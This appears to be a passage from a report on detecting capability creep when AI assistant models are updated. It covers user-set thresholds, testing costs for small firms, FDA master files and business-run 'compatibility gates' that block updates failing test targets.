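Ferrario and Hatherley suggest learning some of the boundaries from past cases in which people judged whether a system was still performing acceptably. A provider could do something similar for an assistant by showing users pairs of rows from the record, asking whether they would want to decide again, and setting the threshold where most say yes. This threshold matches the meaning of a "large" change in capability creep, although cautious users would still want an earlier warning than most.

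All of this is harder for small firms. The permission columns take almost no effort to fill in, since the software already stores those settings. Testing 1,000 requests three times at one cent each would cost $30 per update. Staff time is the larger burden. If 160 outcomes have changed and each takes two minutes to inspect, the inspection takes more than five hours. A company with ten million users can easily spare that time, but one with two employees may postpone the update or skip the inspection.

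It would be better for the model's developer to do the shared testing once than to exempt small firms, because a tiny company's assistant can empty a bank account as easily as a large one's. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists "foundation model device master files" among the topics in the FDA's discussion paper. A master file lets a supplier give the agency confidential information once, and several manufacturers can then rely on it in their own applications. Each small firm would still have to test its own prompts and permissions.

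### Gates that a business can set up itself

A business that builds on somebody else's model can also compare versions without waiting for the provider or a regulator. Chishti and colleagues propose that it take three steps:

1. Write a "production contract", a list of measurable rules that the model must meet in its product.
2. Group its tests by the kind of damage a failure would cause.
3. Set up a "compatibility gate" that blocks an update, pending a review, if any group of tests misses its target.

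In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format all its structured data correctly and produce no security failures. The separate test groups proved useful in their small trial, where login and database code stayed fairly stable while structured data became less reliable. When a model fails, the business can rewrite its prompts, change its procedures or switch to a fallback model, and then test again.

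The targets stay the same from one update to the next, so a gate can catch a slow decline that a rolling comparison would miss. But these gates test for failures, so an assistant that had become 85% more capable would pass easily. A business that wants to control creep should add upper limits to its contract, such as "reaches no accounts except email and calendar" or "never writes to a new client without approval".

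Chishti and colleagues set their thresholds by intuition. Chance can also cause false alarms when a test set is small. With only 25 tests, a model that passes 97% in the long run would still miss a target of more than 95% about one time in six.

A gate can hold back an update only if the business can stay on the old version. Otherwise, the tests can detect the change only after customers have started using it. Even a business that uses a dated snapshot must eventually replace it. When it tests the replacement against the version it approved, perhaps a year earlier, it will see all the changes since then at once.
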